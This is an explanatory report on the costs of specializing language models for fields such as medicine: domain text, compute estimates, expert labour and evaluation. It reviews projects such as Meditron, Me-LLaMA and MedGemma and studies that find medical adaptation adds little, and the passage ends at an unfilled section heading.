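# What It Costs to Specialize an AI Model: Domain Text, Compute and Expert Data

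## What it takes to specialize a language model

Domain specialization is further training meant to make a general language model better at one field, such as medicine, law or chemistry. It usually starts from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) anyone can download and change. Meditron, an open medical model, is an early example. Someone who downloads a model to specialize it is a downstream actor, meaning they did not build the model but benefit from what its developer already spent. What they still have to buy depends on which kinds of training they add.

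### How a model gets its abilities

A specialized model is made from an existing general model, called the base model. The base model's developer begins with pretraining, gathering an enormous body of text and splitting it into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 to 100 billion tokens that accustomed them to long documents. Shorter stages of post-training then turned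 the result into a usable assistant. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The base stages took about 47 of those days, and a developer who specializes the model gets the result of those stages for free.

Continued pretraining repeats the same prediction exercise on a large body of raw text from one field, because ordinary web text is a poor sample of specialist writing. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point to the rare terms, abbreviations and structured clinical reasoning of medical language. They trained a very small model (0.1 billion parameters) on medical text for 25,000 steps, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 27.3 early in this stage to 13.6.

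In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples, each a question or instruction followed by a good answer. The arithmetic is much the same as in continued pretraining, but the examples show the model what a task looks like and what form the answer should take. They can also include the intermediate reasoning. Fine-tuning uses far less text. To compare methods for medical tasks in three languages, Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, assembled 2.4 billion words for continued pretraining, 4 million for instruction examples and 46 million for worked reasoning. The smaller sets are more expensive per word because a person or another model has to write each answer.

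In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being shown an example answer, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that sell them training tasks. They explain that common methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time before training on a task began. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally, which is one reason developers usually put it last. It requires tasks, reliable graders and a good deal of chip time to generate attempts.

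Published projects differ too much to give a typical share of compute for each stage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which adapted a model to Indian languages, used about 25,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for the main phase of continued pretraining, about 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) took 327 combined. Much of the difference is because the Indian project trained on 974 billion tokens in its main pretraining phase. Both projects taught models languages rather than sciences, so they are only a rough guide to what a medical or chemical model would need.

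### Refusal removal and capability gain

Developers train many released models to decline certain requests. Refusal removal means changing a model so that it no longer declines them, without teaching it anything new about the field. Capability gain means extending what the model can do in the field beyond what the base model could do when it did not refuse. Refusal removal is cheap, according to published work. Capability gain is much harder to price, and everything that follows is about it.

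Confusing a model's capability with its tendency to answer leads to bad measurements. Suppose a base model can answer half the questions on a test correctly but leaves most of those unanswered. After further training, it answers half the test correctly. Its score has risen a great deal even though its capability hasn't. A fair comparison needs a base model that attempts the questions. Otherwise, a reported improvement could come mostly from the trained model attempting more of them.

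### Four costs, and the skill they presuppose

The first cost is domain text, and its price depends largely on who holds it. Rahman and colleagues selected about 3 billion tokens of medical passages from general web text, without using a curated medical source. Italian medical text was harder for Ferrazzi and colleagues to find. An existing collection gave them 1.1 billion words of medical English but only 140 million of Italian, so they added scientific literature and emergency department notes from an Italian hospital to reach 405 million. Developers can't get such notes without a hospital's cooperation, however large their budget.

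Compute, the chip time that training uses, is the easiest cost to estimate, and the method comes below.

Expert labour is the work of qualified people who write tasks and answers, select material, or write rubrics (lists of separately scored criteria) for grading open-ended work. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said a single reinforcement learning task costs $200 to $2,000. The market they describe is mainly for software and office tasks, so this price may not apply to tasks written by other specialists, such as consultant radiologists.

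A budget also needs to cover evaluation, the testing that shows whether the training worked. This is easy to overlook because training itself produces encouraging numbers. In the *MedLLM* run, perplexity fell by half, yet the model still scored very low on MedQA, an exam built around clinical cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's tiny size, not the training. Test results can also be unreliable if exam questions have leaked into the training text. The same team searched its text for 20-word overlaps with the exams it planned to use, read the 22 suspicious passages it found, and concluded that they were only shared biomedical phrases. Ettinger and colleagues found that small trial models could score at chance on some tasks, with differences too slight to separate from random variation, so they built a new suite of tests to help them choose between sets of training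 data. In a field with no public exam, a qualified person has to write one, which adds to the cost of expert labour.

All four costs depend on the team's engineering skill. Even a well-equipped team loses time to crashes, and Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports a further 775 GPU-hours spent on failed attempts at reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier lean towards supervised fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. A team can hire people with the necessary skill, but without them it will probably waste compute or end up with a model worse than the one it downloaded.

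### From parameters and tokens to dollars

The standard estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the estimate in this form, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to change the parameters. This involves two calculations, one for the parameters themselves and one for the intermediate values inside the network, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. That adds 4 operations, for a total of 6 per parameter per token.

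To turn FLOPs into chip time, one needs the chip's peak speed and its utilization, the fraction of that peak which a real training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's model database, puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50%. The conversion is then:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

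Cost = GPU-hours × rental price per hour

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) provides the figures for an example, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4 billion × 320 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. An Nvidia A100 peaks at 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at 40% utilization the training takes about 17,200 GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, it costs roughly $26,000.

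The estimate is close to measured runs. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens at a sustained 382 trillion operations per second per chip. The formula predicts about 740 GPU-hours, and the run took 790. Utilization can be lower in bigger projects. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it was about 30%, based on the formula and the chip time for the main pretraining phase. That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, though the chip time includes restarts after crashes.

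Specialization uses far fewer tokens than pretraining, so the compute can cost surprisingly little. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of domain text takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilization the training takes about 340 GPU-hours. On November 28, 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which puts the compute bill at about $1,000. Ten times the parameters or ten times the text would cost ten times as much.

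Such a figure is best treated as a floor, partly because it covers one successful run with no mistakes. *It's All Training* (2026), a project that generated its own training text, used 16,044 GPU-hours, but only 6,145 went into producing the final corpus. The rest was exploratory development. Many published totals leave such work out. The accounting for the Indian-language model excludes tests, retries and discarded runs. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on counting compute under the EU's AI Act also let developers omit exploratory research and failed experiments. That is reasonable for a regulator interested in what went into the finished model, but a newcomer has to pay for the failures too.

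The formula also fits some kinds of training better than others. It ignores most of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, N should count only the active parameters. The formula fits reinforcement learning worst. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes 6, so generation should be around a quarter of the work. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and these took up most of the clock time.

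Rental prices are the least stable part of the calculation. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Prices on a single date also vary with the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 completed rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Ettinger and colleagues priced their 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $2.75 million. At the late-November 2026 price, the same work would cost about $4 million. GPU-hours are therefore a better basis than dollars for comparing projects from different years.

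No comparable formula exists for text, expert labour or evaluation, and people who build and study specialized models disagree about where the money should go. Some think training on a field's own text produces ability worth a high price. Others think general models already supply most of the capability, so domain training adds little. A third group thinks the main cost is expert judgement, because qualified people must decide what a good answer is before a model can learn to give one.

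## The case that domain training is worth a high price

Most builders of specialized models start from the claim that general models train largely on the open web, where sound writing about any one profession is scarce and mixed with a lot of unsound writing. Chen, Romanou and colleagues (2024) argue in *MEDITRON* that this holds general models back in specialized fields, and they propose continuing pretraining on a field's own literature. They think fine-tuning on worked examples doesn't substantially change what a model knows. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) agree in *Me-LLaMA* that instruction examples can't make up for knowledge the base model lacks.

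Supporters of expensive domain training argue that real competence needs billions of tokens of specialist text and enough chips to train a large model on all of it. In 2026, Rahman and colleagues still called this approach, known as continued pretraining, the dominant way to build medical models. Medicine is the best place to check whether the money is well spent, because several teams have published their token counts, chip time and comparisons with the base model.

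### Meditron

Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, built Meditron from Llama 2, an open-weight model family that Meta released in 2023. They trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions each on a corpus of 48.1 billion tokens. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 42 billion of those tokens came from full research papers in PubMed, the main public index of biomedical literature, and most of the rest from abstracts of other papers. Clinical guidelines, which advise doctors how to treat particular conditions, made up only 113 million tokens, or 0.2% of the corpus, although the team had to write software to collect them from 16 sources. Another 420 million tokens were general text, included because training on new material tends to erode what a model learned earlier. Mixing in some of the old kind of text,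 known as replay, limits this loss.

The team settled on this mixture after trial runs with the smaller model. Adding replay to the research papers raised the average score on four medical tests by 1.6 points, and adding abstracts and guidelines raised it by almost 3 more. Adding 10 billion tokens of code, which some researchers had hoped would improve reasoning, lowered the average by 7 points. That left the model worse than a version of Llama 2 with no medical pretraining.

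The finished 70-billion-parameter model beat Llama 2 by a modest margin. With five example questions in the prompt, it averaged 63.3% over five tests (two of them versions of the MedQA exam), compared with 60.8% for Llama 2. The team then fine-tuned both models on each test's training questions and took the most common answer from several attempts at each question. The model then averaged 72.0%, compared with 69.2% for Llama 2, and scored 70.2% on MedQA with four answer options, compared with 63.8%.

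PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, contributes a lot to the first of these averages. Scores on that test rose by 6 points within the first 10 billion tokens. The average over the other four tests rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and after 31 billion tokens it was still slightly below Llama 2's. All of that gain came in the last third of the run. Hernández Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that large-scale training is worthwhile. They may be right, but the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, was also falling towards its minimum at that point, and this often raises scores by itself. The smaller model showed no gain on the five-option MedQA, scoring 28.7% against Llama 2's 29.1%.

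By April 2024 the team had raised the larger model's four-option MedQA score to 75.8%. The corpus was the same size as before, so the extra 5.6 points probably came from later training or better prompting. Chen and colleagues also recruited sixteen physicians, who wrote difficult questions from clinical practice and graded the answers. Most of them judged the model's expertise to be as good as a medical resident's after one to five years of experience. Their judgments are better evidence of useful competence than an exam score, though they don't separate the effect of the medical text from that of Llama 2's original training.

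### Me-LLaMA

Xie and colleagues thought Meditron and its predecessors had been trained on too little medical text and too few kinds of it. They continued pretraining the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 129 billion tokens. Of these, 75% came from biomedical literature, 5% from clinical notes and radiology reports in MIMIC (a de-identified hospital collection), and 20% from general text. They then fine-tuned the models on 214,595 instruction examples, which included patient questions, exam-style flash cards and tasks based on hospital records.

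The share of general text was much larger than Meditron's 1%, and Xie and colleagues think this mattered. They report that Meditron lost about 1% on general tasks, while their own models improved on both general and medical tasks. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If Xie and colleagues are right, a good part of the compute used for specialization, here a fifth of the pretraining compute, goes to preserving abilities the base model already had.

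Token totals are a loose guide to how much medicine different projects covered. Xie and colleagues started with fewer full papers than the Meditron team (just over 3 million, compared with 5 million) but counted about twice as many biomedical tokens. Repeated passages or lighter cleaning could explain the difference.

The measured benefit of the training depends heavily on the comparison. With no examples and no fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.5% on MedQA, and the version with medical pretraining scored 28.1%. Random guessing among five options would get 20%, so a score of 0.5% means that the raw model almost never produced an answer in the required form, and the comparison mostly measures whether a model answers. The chat version of Llama 2, which does follow instructions, scored 37.6%, compared with 52.3% for the finished Me-LLaMA chat model. When Xie and colleagues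 fine-tuned both base models on the exam's own training questions, the medical model scored 62.3% and Llama 2 scored 59.8%. This 2.5-point gain is the fairest measure of what the 129 billion tokens added.

Exam scores may understate the model's abilities. Under the same fine-tuned conditions, its score for judging whether a statement follows from a biomedical text rose from 0.45 to 0.57 (out of 1), and its score for sorting medical transcripts by specialty rose from 0.46 to 0.54. Xie and colleagues also tested the chat model on 70 hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An internal medicine specialist who checked the results found that it named the correct diagnosis more often than GPT-4 did. These results are the strongest support for paying for domain text because they come closer to clinical work than multiple-choice questions do, though the diagnostic comparison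 relies on a single human judge and an early version of GPT-4.

Results from the same project also support spending less. Pretraining the larger model took about 700 hours on 160 A100 chips, or 112,000 GPU-hours. Instruction tuning took three passes of about 70 hours each on 8 chips, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, and raised the MedQA score without examples from 28.1% to 52.3%. Some of that gain again comes from the model learning to answer in the right form, but Xie and colleagues still advise teams with limited resources to put instruction tuning first.

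### Training a medical model from scratch

The Chinese company Baichuan went much further and trained a series of medical models from scratch. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that its researchers did so after disappointing preliminary experiments with continued pretraining. They found it difficult to improve a finished model's medical ability without sacrificing its general ability. The problem was worst with models that had gone through annealing, the final phase of pretraining, in which developers lower the learning rate and usually bring in their best data. The researchers suggest that adding more domain text or adjusting the learning rate may be ineffective. They don't claim that continued pretraining fails, and they discuss the problem in two paragraphs without scores, so it is hard to know how thoroughly they tried.

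Their alternative was a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The first 12 trillion were mostly general, relatively easy text. The next 6 trillion contained more medicine and harder material, and the last 2 trillion were the most complex. A team of medical experts assembled over a trillion tokens of papers, textbooks, case records and guidelines from more than 200 sources, and other models wrote over 100 billion tokens of medical reasoning.

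The model averaged 72.2% over 22 medical tests. Qwen2.5, a general open-weight family, scored 65.4% at the same size and 70.5% at 72 billion parameters, while GPT-4o scored 75.0%. Beating a model five times its size is impressive, but Baichuan and Qwen's developers used different data and post-training, so we can't tell from this result whether starting from scratch made the difference. A better test would be to continue pretraining a general 14-billion-parameter model on the same medical collection.

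If Baichuan's researchers are right about finished models, specialization gets more expensive as base models improve, because developers now routinely anneal their models. The rival explanation is that a heavily trained model has already learned most of the medicine in public text. That would also account for a later finding that many medical models don't beat their base models.

### MedGemma and medical images

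Google's medical models suggest that whether domain training is worth a high price depends on what the base model has already trained on. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes two main versions, built on the open-weight Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. Google added no medical text to the pretraining of either one because it considered Gemma 3's original mixture large and general enough. The 27-billion-parameter text version had no further pretraining at all. Google post-trained it on about 400,000 medical questions, half of them written by a model, and it learned largely by imitating a larger model's answers.

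The medical model's MedQA score rose from 74.9% to 87.7%. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation Google allowed it when answering, and part from MedQA's training questions, which were among the 400,000. On MedXpertQA, a harder exam that Google kept out of training, the score rose from 15.7% to 25.7%. Gains of this size without any new domain text count against the view that competence requires a large corpus.

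The results were different for images. For the 4-billion-parameter version, Google first trained the part of the model that processes pictures on over 33 million captioned medical images, nearly all of them small patches of microscope slides. It then continued pretraining so that the language model could use the new image features. Medical images had only 10% of the weight in that stage's training mixture, and the rest was general data. On a test of identifying tissue in slide patches, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 69.8%, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.7%. On a collection of chest X-rays that the model hadn't trained on, its score rose from 32.0 to 50.1 out of 100, compared with 39.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

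The 2026 update follows the same pattern. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google added about 606,000 chest X-rays, 283,000 CT studies, 168,000 MRI studies and 336,000 whole microscope slides to the training data. The model's accuracy in classifying MRI scans rose from 51.3% to 64.7%, against 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its score for describing whole slides rose from 2.2 to 49.4, against 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. The slide score measures how closely the wording matches hospital reports from the same collection as the training data, so some of the gain probably comes from learning the reports' phrasing. The small model scored 69.1% on MedQA, against 95.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and did worse than its predecessor on five older tests, three of them about X-rays and scans.

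This is the best current evidence that domain training is worth a high price. General training data contains a lot of medical writing but relatively few pathology slides, and domain training helped most where general data was scarcest. A specialist corpus is therefore worth more in a field whose important material isn't on the public web, either because it consists of images or because institutions keep it private. Such material also costs more to gather, and most of Google's new collections came from hospitals and imaging networks.

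### Pricing the runs

The compute formula given earlier reproduces the published figures well. For Meditron-70B:

C = 6 × 70 billion × 48.1 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOPs

GPU-hours = 2.0 × 10²² ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 45,000

The estimate assumes an A100 at 40% utilization, as in the earlier example. EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-70B-v1.0* gives 42,496 GPU-hours, or 332 hours on 128 chips. The team measured 42.3% utilization, which accounts for the difference from the estimate. However, 332 hours is also how long 48 billion tokens would take at the team's quoted speed of 40,200 tokens a second. The total therefore seems to have been calculated from that speed, with no allowance for crashes or restarts.

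For Me-LLaMA-70B, the same steps give 5.4 × 10²² FLOPs and about 120,000 GPU-hours. Xie and colleagues' figures imply 112,000 GPU-hours, which corresponds to 43% utilization.

Anyone repeating this work now would probably use newer chips. The H100 has about 3.2 times the A100's peak speed, so at 40% utilization Meditron-70B would take about 14,200 H100-hours and Me-LLaMA-70B about 38,000. At $2.95 an hour, the rate EconoTimes reported for late November 2026, those runs would cost roughly $42,000 and $112,000. On A100s at $1.50 an hour, the rate in the earlier worked example, the published GPU-hours would cost about $64,000 and $168,000. Baichuan's 14-billion-parameter model used 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, over 80 times as many as Meditron-70B, and would cost about $3.5 million at the H100 rate.

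The table compares the projects. Figures marked "est." come from the formula at 40% utilization, and all dollar figures use the H100 rate.

| Model | Base model | Training material | Compute | Cost today | People disclosed | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 48.1B tokens | 4,500 A100-hours (est.) | $4,200 | Same team as 70B | Five-test average 38.6 → 42.8 |
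| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 48.1B tokens | 42,496 A100-hours | $42,000 | 20 authors; later 16 physicians | Five-test average 60.8 → 63.3 |
| Me-LLaMA-13B | Llama 2 13B | 129B tokens | 22,400 A100-hours (est.) | $21,000 | Same team as 70B | MedQA, fine-tuned, 46.7 → 49.3 |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | Llama 2 70B | 129B tokens | 112,000 A100-hours | $112,000 | 18 authors | MedQA, fine-tuned, 59.8 → 62.3 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | None | 20T tokens | 3.7 million A100-hours (est.) | $3.5 million | A team of medical experts, size not given | No base; 72.2 against 65.4 for Qwen2.5-14B |
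| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 33M image–text pairs, 400,000 questions | Google TPU chips | – | – | Slide patches 37.1 → 69.8 |
| MedGemma 27B (text) | Gemma 3 27B | 400,000 questions | Google TPU chips | – | – | MedQA 74.9 → 87.7 |

The scores come from different tests under different conditions, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they give a rough idea of what the money bought. On the fairer comparisons, the two Llama 2 projects gained 2 or 3 points from compute that cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. Costs have since fallen. FriendliAI's *Apertus 70B MeditronFO* lists 199 GPU-hours for training a recent 70-billion-parameter successor to Meditron on machine-written answers.

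### What the bills leave out

Trial runs are the easiest omission to estimate. Hernández Cano and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on five mixtures besides the one they chose, each with roughly 37 to 41 billion tokens. If each run went through its mixture once, the formula gives about 18,000 A100-hours in total, which would add over 40% to the compute for the 70-billion-parameter run. Given how the code-heavy mixture affected the scores, the trials were probably worth it.

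Salaries are probably the largest omission. None of these projects reports its payroll or working hours, and the number of authors is a poor substitute because some contribute for years and others for a week. But a few months' pay for even a handful of Meditron's 20 authors would exceed $42,000. Some of their time went on engineering, which GPU-hour totals don't measure. Nvidia's training library didn't support Llama 2, so the team extended it and worked out how to split a 70-billion-parameter model across 16 machines on a campus network designed for smaller jobs. Both university teams also had free or subsidized access to a large cluster, which an outsider would have to rent.

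Corpus cleaning took more staff time. For Meditron's research papers, it meant removing references, tables and figures, marking up citations and formulas, discarding duplicates and filtering out other languages. Each guideline source needed its own collection software. Baichuan's trillion tokens of curated medical text must have taken far more work. The company calls the effort extensive but gives no figure.

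Licences were cheap for these teams largely because they were doing open research. Only 8 of Meditron's 16 guideline sources allowed redistribution, so the team could release about 36,000 of its 46,000 guideline documents. Researchers need credentials and a data use agreement to use the MIMIC hospital notes. Several of Xie and colleagues' instruction sets, including 34,000 medical flash cards, carry non-commercial terms. The owners of another set, which contains online conversations with doctors, reserve their rights. A company would have to negotiate for this material or replace it. Someone willing to break the law could ignore the terms on anything already online, but could not get unreleased hospital records that way.

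Imitation training has another hidden cost. MedGemma learned from a larger Google model, and the project's accounts don't include the cost of training that model. A downstream developer can sometimes use someone else's model in the same way, which may save them money, but only because someone already paid to train it.

### Domain training as a share of the original compute

Even the larger of these projects took far less compute than training its base model. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining doesn't change the number of parameters, so compute grows in proportion to tokens. Meditron therefore took 2.4% as much compute as the original training, and Me-LLaMA took 6.5%. By the formula, the original training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, which would cost about $1.7 million at the same H100 rate.

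The European Union uses a share of the original training compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must, for example, document how they trained them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a modifier becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances", when the modification uses more than a third of that compute. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The threshold is meant to spare ordinary businesses that fine-tune a model, and the Commission expects most of them to stay below it.

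The two medical projects, Meditron and Me-LLaMA, would have stayed far below a third of Llama 2's training compute. To reach that level, a developer would have to train the full model on about 670 billion tokens, 14 times Meditron's corpus and 5 times Me-LLaMA's.

The result could be different if Meta had kept its compute figures secret. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note from the London law firm Slaughter and May, describes fallback thresholds for modifiers who can't know or estimate the original model's compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the fallback is a third of 10²³ FLOPs, or about 3.3 × 10²². Me-LLaMA-70B, at 5.4 × 10²², would exceed that, but Meditron-70B would not. For a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the fallback is a hundred times higher, at a third of 10²⁵, and both runs would fall far below it.

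As the law firm explains, the threshold is an indicative test for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a weak proxy for such a change. The same modification becomes a smaller share of the original compute as base models take more compute to train. Me-LLaMA's 129 billion tokens would be 0.6% of the training of a same-sized model already trained on 20 trillion. The measure also leaves out the quality of the data and the expertise behind it, and it would miss the removal of a model's refusals almost entirely.

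Most importantly for the high-price view, the largest text gains in the table didn't come from the largest training runs. With no further pretraining, MedGemma 27B gained almost 13 points on MedQA, twice Meditron-70B's best gain on the same exam. Its base model already scored 74.9%, higher than Meditron-70B's score in 2023 after all its medical training.

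## The case that general models already supply most of the capability

A general model like Gemma 3 can outscore Meditron, which doesn't surprise sceptics of domain training. They argue that strong general models have already been trained on most public specialist text, so training on it again adds little, and that the next general release soon overtakes the specialist model. If they are right, a downstream actor gets most of the capability by downloading a general model, and the medical projects paid for capability that later general models would have supplied anyway.

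Researchers can test whether general models already supply most of the capability by comparing a specialized model with its base model, to see how much the extra training added, and with later general models, to see how long the advantage lasted.

### Medical models against their own base models

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared each of ten medical language models, and two that also process images, with the base model it was built from. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and included both versions of Meditron. Earlier results were open to doubt because only six of the nine projects behind these models had compared their model with its base model, and none had tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

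The questions came from 22 text datasets, eight of them based on clinical notes, and from eight image datasets. A model's score can swing with trivial details of the prompt, such as whether the word "Question" is marked with asterisks or hash marks. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose a prompt for each model separately. They used practice questions to test up to 110 combinations of layout and solved examples, and kept the combination that scored best.

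Many of the tests are also small enough for luck to matter, so the team used the bootstrap. They drew questions at random from a test, allowing repeats, until they had a set as large as the original, then recorded the difference in accuracy between the two models. They did this 10,000 times. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of those differences lay entirely above zero, a loss if it lay entirely below, and a tie otherwise.

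The table gives results as percentages of all model-dataset pairings. "Fine-tuned" means both models first trained on the dataset's own practice questions.

| Questions | Condition | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
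| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |
| Images | No examples | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Images | Three examples | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Images | Fine-tuned | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the medical models lost more often than they won on every kind of question. Their worst result, on clinical notes with three solved examples in the prompt, comes from only 30 comparisons. Most of the notes were too long to fit alongside the examples, so only three datasets remained, two of them about the meaning of abbreviations.

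Some of the losses are also due more to badly formed answers than to missing knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, the loss rate with three examples in the prompt fell from 38.2% to 14.6% on knowledge questions and from 56.7% to 43.3% on clinical notes, while the win rates changed much less. So the evidence that medical training harms a model is weaker than the evidence that it adds little.

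The team then repeated the comparison, this time tuning the prompt only for the medical model and counting any higher score as a win. The medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions without examples, and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images. The models were the same as before, so the increase came from the looser method, which probably also explains some of the gains reported in the wider literature.

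The medical models did best after fine-tuning. On knowledge questions they won more than half the comparisons and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. Xie and colleagues measured a similar gain of 2.5 points for Me-LLaMA under similar conditions, so further medical training seems to bring a small, real improvement on exams. On clinical notes, fine-tuning left almost no difference between the medical and general models. The two medical models built on Llama 3 won less often on knowledge questions than most of those built on the older Llama 2, perhaps because newer base models already know more medicine, though seven models are too few to be sure. To save compute, Jeong and colleagues mostly fine-tuned small sets of added parameters, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might have given different results.

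The image results look inconsistent with Google's success with MedGemma. The most likely explanation is that the training images came from different sources. The two models Jeong and colleagues tested were trained mainly on figures from published papers and textbooks, while MedGemma was trained on tens of millions of slide patches and scans. Tests of two models on a handful of datasets can't rule out a benefit from training on images that general models have rarely seen.

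### Clinical work beyond exams

In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 biomedical models with their base models on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the 12 did worse. They note that earlier favourable results came mainly from multiple-choice tests. Exams are a poor stand-in for clinical work and may overstate how good medical models are.

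Other researchers have found much the same. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) reports that biomedical models did well on widely used exams but unevenly on descriptions of clinical cases they hadn't seen before. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could judge how well researchers had reported their trials. The medical models Meditron, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM did worse than their general counterparts. The researchers were surprised because the medical models had trained on similar articles. They also point out that a model could assess most of the criteria by searching the article in its prompt, which general models already do well.

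One plausible cause of these declines is that training on medical text eroded abilities the models already had. The Meditron and Me-LLaMA teams tried to limit this loss by mixing in general text. A smaller project that skips this step, or gets the mixture wrong, could easily produce a model that loses more in reading comprehension and instruction-following than it gains in medicine.

If a general model can find the answer in a document, supplying the document may be cheaper than training on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The 2024 comparison of biomedical and general models recommends exploring this instead of further training. The user still has to obtain the text, but needs no training compute and can switch to a better base model. Retrieval is less useful for skills that no document fully explains,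 such as reading a slide or knowing which result to distrust.

### How far these comparisons reach

Defenders of domain training can fairly object that the models in these studies are old. The models Jeong and colleagues tested were all built on general models released in 2023 or 2024, and most were trained on published papers or exam questions. More recent projects rely more on post-training, which produced MedGemma's gain on MedQA. The studies are good evidence against paying to train a model on the public literature again, but they don't show that carefully made tasks and answers are a waste of money.

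A second limitation is that Jeong and colleagues tested only closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers. They accept that medical training might help with open-ended work, such as answering patients or writing discharge instructions. Dada and colleagues' results make this less likely but don't rule it out, since their six tasks cover a small part of medicine.

Some base models may also have trained on the same text as their medical versions. Commonly used public pretraining collections often include PubMed papers, and few developers disclose exactly what they used. This overlap would explain why training on the text again adds so little, so it gives buyers little reason to doubt the finding. But the finding may not extend to fields whose text developers have deliberately removed from their training data, because the base model would start with less and further training could add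 more.

### GPT-Rosalind

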